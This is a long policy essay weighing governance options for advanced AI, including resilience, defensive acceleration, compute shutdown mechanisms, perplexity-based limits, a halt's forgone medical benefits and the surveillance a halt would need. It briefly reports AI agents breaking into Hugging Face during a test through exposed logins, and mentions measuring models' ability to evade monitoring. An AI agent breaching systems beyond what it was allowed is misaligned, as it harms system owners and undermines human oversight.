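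The approach known as resilience includes reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, helping defenders to use AI and encouraging competition, including from open models that anyone can download. Its supporters oppose policies that try to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted providers, because these are hard to enforce and leave everyone exposed if one of them fails. Resilience would preserve almost all of AI's benefits and would need no new central authority.

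The Hugging Face break-in weakens the part of this argument that relies on slow adoption. It happened during a test, before anybody had trusted the agents with a real job, and slow adoption is little protection against a system that can act where nobody has adopted it. A supporter of resilience can reply that the agents used exposed logins, which ordinary security practice should have removed. That is a good reason to spend more on security, but it does not show that defenders could keep up with much more capable agents.

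Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more worried about superintelligence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc": speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as better vaccines, better air filters, and software that its makers can prove free of certain flaws. Buterin would choose which technologies to speed up, whereas Tabarrok would speed up progress in general and expects antidotes to follow.

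Buterin also makes a political argument for defence, that people who can easily protect themselves have less need of a powerful ruler. He gives Switzerland as an example, since its mountains made it hard to conquer. If he is right, better defences would reduce both the danger of catastrophe and the demand for a world authority. But some defensive research also helps attackers, since an AI that finds flaws in software can be used to exploit them as well as repair them.

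OpenAI also thinks the future would be safer if many people shared power and helped to build what it calls a "resilience ecosystem". But OpenAI makes money by distributing AI widely, so its support is weak evidence for this view. Altman has linked resilience to a slower pace, saying, according to Axios, that society may need time to "harden" against new capabilities. A slowdown for this purpose would involve specific tasks, such as repairing vulnerable software, so it would have a clearer end than one that lasts until there is a general proof of safety.

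### Sharing the power to stop

In case better defences are not enough, Buterin suggested in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) first making developers and users of AI liable for harm. If that failed, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. Large AI chips would contain a component that needed fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would authorise either every chip or none, so the signatories could not stop a rival's computers while keeping their own running.

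This is a clever protection against favouritism, but the pause's 99% cut in computing power would shut down most existing AI models, which MIRI's halt would leave in use. Chips already in use would also lack the component, so governments would have to start replacing them years before the emergency.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on rivalry between states instead. They expect that a state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every major power knew this would happen, none would have much to gain from a sudden bid for dominance. States could keep developing AI at a similar pace without having to obey a world authority.

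Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Under this doctrine, by contrast, a government would have to decide whether to attack based on intelligence about what a computer in another country would soon be able to do. It might start a war by acting on a false alarm, or act too late because it waited for certainty.

States could keep most of their advanced chips in a few secure places and agree to give each member its own means of shutting them down, which would be less dangerous than bombing them. This arrangement has an advantage over a powerful inspectorate because a state cannot use the power to stop a project to run one. A state could still threaten a shutdown to extract favours.

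The risk of an unjustified shutdown depends heavily on how many states must agree to one. Suppose that five states each have a 10% chance in a given year of wanting a shutdown for a bad reason, and decide independently. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of an unjustified shutdown that year is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. If two have to agree, it falls to about 8%, but then a single state that correctly sees a danger cannot order a shutdown.

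In September 2026 Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, proposed a global citizens' assembly to give ordinary people a part in these decisions. Members of a citizens' assembly, chosen by lottery, hear from experts and discuss the matter before making recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly's recommendation on abortion led to a 2018 referendum in which voters lifted the country's ban.

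Such an assembly would partly answer Häggström's complaint that nobody has asked the world's population what risk it would accept. Its members might include people who want a cure soon and people who would rather wait. Because they would serve only temporarily, they would have no careers to protect by prolonging a ban, unlike the officials of a permanent inspectorate. But the people who choose the experts and write the questions can influence the result. A global assembly also could not make governments follow its advice.

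### A single international project

Emery‑Xu and colleagues call a single project run by states an "international monopoly". They compare it with three other ways to govern military AI: a non-proliferation regime with rules about use, intrusive monitoring of development in every country, and domination by whichever power gets far enough ahead.

They argue that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty. If only one project is legal, inspectors outside it mainly have to confirm that no other large project exists, rather than learn what each of several countries' permitted projects is doing and whether it is safe.

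Many scholars and policymakers preferred a monopoly at the start of the nuclear age. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities, but the Soviet Union refused. Emery‑Xu and colleagues find a strong precedent only for non-proliferation. They know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They conclude it is too early to say which regime would be most feasible for AI.

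A joint project could keep many of the benefits that would be lost under a halt, because its researchers could go on developing AI for medicine and science. With no legal competitor, they would also feel less pressure to cut corners. But a single organisation would decide what to build and who could use it, and nobody outside would have a comparable system for checking its claims. A faction that took over the project might gain power over the whole world.

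In each of nine Twitter polls that Buterin reported in 2023, a majority would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years than let a single company, government or multinational body monopolise it. People who answer Twitter polls are not typical of humanity, so the results only weakly suggest that a monopoly might have less public support than a temporary halt.

### The companies' proposals

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies face a prisoner's dilemma in which all of them might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each has a reason to continue whatever the others do.

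Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026). According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he did not think any company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want to continue building smarter AI, and they value competition between companies partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power. But they wrote that they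 would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model reads *N* words and gives probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> to the word that actually comes next at each step, its average error, or loss, is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

and its perplexity is e<sup>*L*</sup>. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.) A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. With a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10, so lower scores are better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

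Pachocki had proposed the measure a few days earlier. Under the proposal, companies would promise not to go below an agreed score until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the score as one good measure among several and thanked OpenAI for publishing its scores even though doing so put it at a real disadvantage.

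Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that did not. The education researcher Stephen Downes called the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). His description is harsh, but the plan cannot restrain anyone until it specifies a limit and who will check compliance.

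Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and agreed that the world must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thought a limit based on loss alone would have serious drawbacks.

His main objection is that the score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The comparison below uses a general capability score, where higher is better, with figures from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

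| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also thinks a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. If governments or companies restricted only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

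Kaplan would add measures of what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This would make the limit harder to avoid but also harder to agree on, because people would have to decide how much each measure counts.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessors (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). This is useful, but a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily. Evaluators with a legal right to that access would be harder to exclude.

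*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would not train any model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow progress. They also think companies could cheat, because a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, which would give it a high perplexity.

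An alternative is to limit only the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes rules that would leave companies free to spend the rest on safety research, narrow products and access for outside users. This would preserve more of the benefits than a limit on all computing. Westover and Sheffield think outside access also spreads power and information. Because companies would have an incentive to relabel capability work as safety research, the rules would count doubtful cases as capability work.

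Any common ceiling would also let slower companies catch up if the leader had to stop at it, which would reduce the leader's power. But more companies would then be able to cross the ceiling, and the next agreement would need all of them to join.

### Would limited controls hold?

Advocates of a halt can object that these measures are weakest when they matter most. A developer has the least time to spare when the race is closest, and a company has the most to gain from breaking a limit when its next model would be much more capable than its rivals'. Defences that worked against ordinary criminals might also fail against a superintelligence. And if the first failure caused human extinction, as MIRI expects, nobody could learn from it.

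Bostrom answers that safety research achieves most near the end of AI development. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave a more practical answer in an earlier statement on the governance of superintelligence. They wrote that stopping its development would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. On that view, limited controls are the best anyone can hope for.

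The statement also exposes a weakness in their latest proposal. OpenAI can keep its promise never to build an uncontrollable superintelligence, but that protects no one if another developer builds one. Preventing that would require enforcing the limits on companies that never agreed to them. The objection is therefore convincing against voluntary limits, but less so against an inspected suspension by the United States and China, because governments that would refuse to idle data centres for even 90 days would hardly accept a halt lasting decades.

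Critics of world authority worry instead that limited powers will grow. Inspectors who entered data centres to check a 90-day suspension might stay for the next one, and then ask to see smaller computers. Supporters of limited controls respond with proposals that give officials less power. A leader in AI that uses its own lead to slow down creates no new public power, and neither do the defences Narayanan and Kapoor propose. Any one of Buterin's three signatories could stop the chips from running, but even together they could not direct what the chips do. This response isn't available for a joint laboratory, because its purpose is to put the most powerful AI under one management.

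Weak limits could also lead to stronger powers if a company broke a voluntary agreement and caused a disaster. People who fear a world authority therefore have their own reason to want limits that work.

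## How much benefit a halt would forgo

A halt would keep the benefits of existing models and of narrow systems, which do one kind of task, such as reading X-rays. It would postpone whatever better general models would have achieved in the next few years. Some benefits, such as restoring old people to youthful health, may require superintelligence, and people would go without those for as long as the halt lasted.

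### What AI has done for patients

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

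Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a clearer case. The disease scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico's AI picked out a protein called TNIK as a target and then designed a molecule to block it. This took about 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

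Insilico then tested the drug in a trial with 71 patients. Seventeen received a placebo and the other 54 took one of three doses, with 18 patients on each, according to AJMC, a journal on managed care. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and too short to show that the drug slows the disease.

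On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose of rentosertib, an AI-designed drug, in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. By the FDA's figures, only 25% to 30% of drugs that enter Phase 3 move on, so rentosertib will probably fail unless AI-designed drugs do better than others. They have done better in Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but Bilodeau (2026) warned in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the advantage might not last. One such drug, for the nerve disease ALS, has already failed in an early trial.

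The evidence that AI saves lives today comes from narrow systems in hospitals. In a randomised trial with 15,965 patients, software read electrocardiograms and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the warning group died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of such studies, found no other randomised trial whose main result was a reduction in deaths.

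A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening enrolled 105,934 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but in one group AI scored each image and sent the less suspicious ones to a single radiologist, according to Lund University. In that group, 1.55 women per 1,000 developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group (HealthDay, 2026). The trial was designed to show only that screening with AI was no worse, and it did so while using less of the radiologists' time.

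Results elsewhere are mixed. Another review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, found that decision-support software did better when hospitals built it into their routines than when it only sent alerts. In one American study of 6,848 pneumonia patients, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with such a system. But *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* described the evidence on illness and death as limited, and found the most consistent gains in diagnosis and efficiency.

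A halt that exempted narrow systems would leave all this medical software in use. Even if such a halt had begun in 2019, it would probably have prevented none of these results, including rentosertib.

### Mathematics and the economy

Mathematicians would have lost much more from a halt in 2019. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that physicists use to describe moving fluids. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. Both required AI far more capable than anything available in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites the Navier–Stokes result as a sign that AI is already speeding up research, along with AI coding tools and AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The mathematical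 results are a gain in knowledge, but it may take decades before anyone outside the field benefits.

The economic benefits are harder to find. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate the effect of the data-centre boom in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He found that the construction and equipment had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% together with the rise in share prices. The effect is small because about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports.

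These percentages mostly reflect what companies spend on building AI rather than what AI does for its users, so they are a poor measure of the benefits a halt would forgo. They are more useful for estimating the initial shock of a halt. In Furman's model, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. That would be unpleasant but not a recession. Furman stresses that this is only one model.

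The lasting benefit would come from higher productivity. Furman sees signs of it but calls them "debatable and not large". *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington, is more sceptical. US output per hour of work grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment cannot explain, was only 0.07% after adjusting for how intensively firms used both. Carollo and colleagues also think AI's effect on productivity has been small so far, though they expect it to become large and persistent.

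*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng 2026) reports Furman's July 2026 prediction that growth in output per hour would rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. After ten years of growth at 2.5%, output per hour would be about 10% higher than after ten years at 1.5%. After ten years at 10%, it would be 2.2 times as high as at 1.5%.

In either case, a halt would forgo only part of the gain. Furman also said that people use only a small part of what current models can do, and that productivity would rise even if the models never improved again. By his account, most firms have not really adopted AI, some have become less productive because they pay staff to experiment with it, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it well. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that a technology usually gets better and cheaper before firms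 adopt it, and shows up in national productivity only later. Firms could continue to adopt existing models during a halt, so the economic loss would probably start small and grow as they ran out of new uses for those models.

Any harm that faster progress would do must also be subtracted from the loss. Barnett and Scher of MIRI count slower disruption of society among the advantages of a halt, though they also list fast economic benefit as an advantage of leaving companies alone.

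### The argument from bottlenecks

A medical discovery doesn't help patients until someone has tested it, obtained approval, manufactured it and persuaded doctors to use it. If those stages account for most of the delay, AI that speeds up only the discovery will not help patients much sooner.

Insilico identified the target for its AI-developed drug rentosertib at the end of 2019 and had a candidate drug about 18 months later. After that, its chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The Phase 3 trial needs 320 patients at about 50 hospitals and clinics, and each patient takes the drug or a placebo for a year. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company hopes to enrol the last patient in November 2028, have results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030, almost 11 years after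 it identified the target.

A formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, gives the limit on what faster discovery can achieve. If discovery takes up a share *d* of the total time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1/(1 − *d* + *d*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that finding rentosertib would have taken four years by ordinary methods, and that the remaining stages take nine and a quarter years either way. Then *d* is 4/13.25, or about 30%. Insilico's AI made discovery about 2.7 times faster, which makes the whole process only 1.2 times faster. If discovery took no time at all, the whole process would still be only 1.4 times faster.

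In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei accepted that experiments, trials and institutions would slow AI down, but argued that they would slow it much less than sceptics think. He predicted that AI able to do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and inventing new laboratory methods, could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. In his view, clinical trials take so long largely because most drugs have small or uncertain effects. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within about nine months because the vaccines clearly worked.

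Statistics supports part of this reply. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/*δ*<sup>2</sup>, where *δ* is the size of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. If Insilico needed 80 patients instead of 320 and recruited them at its planned pace, enrolment would take six or seven months instead of 26, and results would arrive about 20 months after the first dose instead of 39. But researchers would still have to watch each patient for a year, and regulators might want more patients to detect rare side effects.

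Better drugs would also fail less often. The FDA's rough figures imply that about 6% of the drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. AI that doubled this share would double the number of new treatments, even if no trial ran faster.

Amodei's argument is weakest for treatments against ageing, where the benefit takes decades to appear. Zhavoronkov hopes that rentosertib will slow ageing, and the Phase 3 trial will measure proteins in patients' bodies that may help show whether it does. But he admits that proving it would require many more experiments. If regulators insisted on evidence that people live longer, no amount of intelligence would produce it within a few years. They might instead accept biological signs of ageing, but someone would first have to show that those signs predict how long people live.

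Nobody has yet built the AI that Amodei described, so it is too early to tell whether he is right. Ray Dogum, who edits a trade publication on drug discovery, wrote in November 2026 that he was "highly doubtful" that AI would cure most diseases within ten years (*Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*). Amodei sells AI, so he benefits when people have high hopes for it. But he called for a slower pace in September 2026, so his optimism about medicine has not led him to oppose every delay.

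Both sides often overlook that slow trials alone do not reduce the benefits a halt would forgo. If every treatment reaches patients six years after its discovery, a discovery that comes five years late reaches them five years late. Bottlenecks reduce the loss only when they limit how many treatments can get through. If hospitals already had enough promising drugs to fill every trial they could run, further discoveries would join a queue, and a halt would mainly shorten the queue.

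Such a queue may exist for some diseases. Insilico's plan implies that each site will recruit only one patient every four months or so, and several similar drugs would compete for the same people. A shortage of volunteers is much less likely for an illness with millions of patients.

### Narrow AI as a substitute

MIRI argues in its summary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that narrow AIs could help solve biological and medical problems during a long moratorium, but it doesn't estimate how much they would help. The results above support this limited claim, since specialised systems have helped to find a drug and reduce hospital deaths. Investors also have confidence in such systems. Dogum's article reports that Isomorphic, which develops AI for drug design, raised $5 billion in 2026. A halt might even increase such investment, because the people and money now devoted to general models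 would become available for other uses.

However, someone has to define the task and collect suitable data before a narrow system can learn anything. Insilico had one tool for choosing a target and another for designing molecules, and human scientists decided what to do with the results. Amodei's prediction depends on AI doing this human work too, so that thousands of copies could pursue different ideas at once. A collection of narrow tools would not do this, however good each was.

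General models also help researchers build narrow ones, for example by writing code. Under a halt, that help would stay at its present level. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved into biotechnology in 2026, which suggests that the companies with the best general models expect them to be useful there. This is weak evidence, because they might make the same move to attract investors.

Narrow AI systems are likely to be a good substitute for general ones when scientists already know what they are looking for, such as a molecule that blocks a particular protein. They are likely to be a poor substitute on problems like Alzheimer's disease or ageing, where it may be that nobody knows which question to ask. Their value also depends on where negotiators draw the line between narrow and general systems, because a strict rule could ban some of the most useful medical models.

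### A treatment five years late

Suppose that unrestricted AI would discover a treatment in 2030. After six years of trials, approval and manufacturing, the treatment would reach patients in 2036 and save 50,000 lives a year. If a halt runs from 2027 to 2032 and development of general AI then resumes where it stopped, everything general AI would have discovered after 2027 comes five years late. The table shows the result under three assumptions about narrow AI.

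| What narrow AI can do during the halt | Discovery | Patients receive it | Delay | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the treatment just as early | 2030 | 2036 | None | None |
| Find it two years later | 2032 | 2038 | 2 years | 100,000 |
| Not find it at all | 2035 | 2041 | 5 years | 250,000 |

If these assumptions are equally likely, the expected number of additional deaths is about 117,000. That is less than half of the 250,000 that an opponent of the halt would estimate by ignoring narrow AI, but it is still a terrible loss.

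Human researchers also limit the loss. If they would have found the treatment in 2033 without AI, the delay could not exceed three years, or 150,000 deaths. Laboratories might also use the halt to collect data that let general AI make faster progress afterwards. But the loss would be larger if experienced researchers left the field and development took years to recover.

Faster approvals would not make up for the delay a halt causes, because governments could speed up approvals without a halt. If they cut the six years to four, patients would receive even the latest discovery in 2039 instead of 2041 under a halt. Without a halt, the same reform would give them the treatment in 2034, so the halt would still delay it by five years.

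The length of the halt matters most when narrow AI fails. In the first two rows, a twenty-year halt causes no more deaths than a five-year halt. In the last row, a twenty-year halt causes a million deaths unless human researchers find the treatment first, and a permanent halt would continue to cause 50,000 deaths a year. People who expect narrow AI to succeed can therefore accept a long halt much more easily than people who do not.

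Almost none of these deaths would occur during the halt. Patients would start to miss the treatment only in 2036, four years after the halt ended, and until then they would continue to receive drugs discovered before the halt. Voters might therefore think that the halt was doing no medical harm.

### Who would bear the loss

As in Bostrom's model, the old and the sick would lose most from a delay. Pulmonary fibrosis mainly affects older adults, and most people diagnosed with it in 2036 would be dead by 2041. Even a two-year delay would be too long for many of them.

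A halt would cause financial losses for shareholders and foreign suppliers. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since the launch of ChatGPT, so their shareholders would lose a great deal. Furman's figures also imply that the boom in data centres adds around $340 billion a year to American imports of equipment. Countries that make chips and computers, such as Taiwan, might therefore suffer more from a halt, relative to the size of their economies, than the United States.

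The effect on poor countries is less clear. Many people there die of treatable illnesses because they cannot get existing medicines. Faster discovery would do little for them at first, but a halt could still add to the usual lag before new drugs arrive. A drug that would have reached a poor country in 2046 with unrestricted AI might not arrive until 2051 if there were a five-year halt.

Poor countries might lose more from a halt. Sustained growth at the rates some enthusiasts predict would lift hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, and a delay would keep them poor for longer. But that depends on the gains reaching them. Even Amodei, who was optimistic about bringing medical advances to the developing world, was less confident that AI would make its economies grow quickly.

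Existing AI may be worth more in poor countries than in rich ones, because poor countries have fewer specialists. Software that lets one radiologist do the work of two is most useful where there are hardly any radiologists. A halt would not ban this software, so the countries behind the halt could offer it as compensation. Scher and colleagues similarly list access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses among the benefits that might persuade states to join the agreement they propose.

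Such an offer would have to be reliable. Under their draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A country without such a facility would depend on computers abroad, and the states that controlled them could cut off its access during a dispute. A treaty could reduce this danger by giving every member a right to a fixed share of computing time, or by placing some monitored facilities in poor countries.

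Access to today's AI would not compensate a patient who needed a treatment that only better AI could discover. Members of the agreement could help such patients more by funding medical research and clinical trials, particularly for diseases where narrow AI has led to little progress.

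## How much surveillance and coercion enforcement would need

Whether a halt would be authoritarian depends largely on what officials would have to do to enforce it. Guarding a few hundred data centres would be much less intrusive than inspecting people's laptops. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets out the necessary powers in enough detail to work out whom they would affect.

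### The powers in MIRI's draft

The draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would have to show officials all of its code and training data, which might include health records or trade secrets. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be in the building and approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

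Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. They chose this limit partly because 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Owners would keep their chips, but they would have to give two weeks' notice before moving them, and officials would have to certify the destruction of broken ones. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. They could install cameras there, measure power use and check records of what the chips were doing. If inspectors still could not rule out banned training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

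The draft would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into faster AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited part of this work. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Each country would set its own penalties, and Scher and colleagues suggest governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

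The table gives a rough idea of how many people these powers would affect. Most of the figures come from Scher and colleagues. The number of data centres is a 2023 estimate cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements.

| Power | Who is affected | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs, approval of medium ones | Developers of general models | Developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the proposed ban by mid-2025 |
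| Monitored facilities | Owners and staff of AI data centres | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres could power 100 or more H100s, though many hold few AI chips; the number of smaller clusters is unknown |
| Chip tracking | Companies that make and sell AI chips | About a million employees, few of whom would deal with inspectors |
| Limits on research | AI researchers | About 5,000 at the leading companies; about 70,000 people attend the top conferences |
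| Interviews and employment checks | People who work or have worked in or near restricted fields | Probably thousands or tens of thousands |
| Sanctions and attacks | Countries that break the rules or refuse to join | Possibly whole populations |

At first, the regime would heavily burden tens of thousands of people but only lightly affect nearly everyone else. Someone who used a chatbot at work and owned a gaming computer would probably never meet an inspector. Whether this would last depends on how hard it is to find hidden chips and how quickly AI becomes cheaper to train.

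### Finding hidden chips

Large data centres are easy to find because they need so much electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities with about 10,000 H100 chips or more, which draw around 10 megawatts. One program for searching satellite images found every facility in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings.

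Sales records help locate chips, but they have gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They also warn that if a government hid a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, other countries could not be sure of finding it.

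Governments would need police powers as well as inspectors. Scher and colleagues list compulsory registration, interviews with technicians who build data centres, surveillance of the black market and sting operations in which officers pose as buyers or sellers of chips. Informants could receive asylum abroad. Many countries already use similar methods against arms smugglers, but an AI regime would apply them to equipment that universities and ordinary businesses own.

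The agreement gives members 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, but Scher and colleagues expect that finding the clusters with between 16 and 100 H100s would take about two years. A government that took the deadline seriously would either miss it or search much more aggressively than Scher and colleagues intend.

A higher limit would require less searching. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed the same ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, with regulation from 10<sup>21</sup>. Two years later, Miotti and several colleagues proposed 10<sup>27</sup> instead, as did Aguirre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, regulation would start at clusters of roughly 100 H100s under Miotti's later plan and 1,000 under Aguirre's. Inspectors would have far fewer buildings to find, but developers could train models with a thousand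 times as much computation as MIRI would allow. The intrusiveness a regime needs therefore depends partly on the safety margin its members want.

### The shrinking cluster

The limits on research look like the most illiberal part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues justify them as a way to avoid something worse. At the rate they cite, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so inspectors would have to watch clusters a third as large each year to keep the same control over what people can build. If the limit starts at 16 chips and the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the limit has to be

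*N*(*t*) = 16/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

With *g* = 3, the limit falls to about 5 chips after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three. A personal computer with a few of the best gaming cards could exceed the three-year limit. Scher and colleagues do not make this calculation for their 16-chip limit, but they warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor all of these computers and say that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable.

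More recent estimates of the rate vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites roughly two to six times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses three as a conservative figure and cites an estimate of about six for modern models. How soon the limit would reach a single chip depends heavily on the rate.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the limit is one H100 |
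|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 8 chips | 4 | 2 | 4 years |
| By a factor of 3 | 5.3 chips | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 years |
| By a factor of 6 | 2.7 chips | 0.4 | 0.07 | 1.5 years |

These figures are illustrative and probably make the problem look too urgent. They are based on the assumption that 16 chips is already the most that people can safely own without supervision, whereas Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limits low to leave room for better algorithms. If a dangerous model took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train today and that requirement fell threefold each year, it would take more than six years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and it would be nearly nine years before one H100 could do the training in two years.

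A halt might also slow algorithmic progress by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If that is right, small clusters have gained less than the averages suggest, and a cap on training would hold back some algorithmic progress. The measurements are also very uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), direct estimates of how much models improve each year on a fixed computing budget differ by a factor of 16.

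Even so, a decades-long halt would need some way to slow research. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. After another jump of that size, the 16-chip limit would immediately have to fall to about two chips. A completely different approach might need very little computation from the start.

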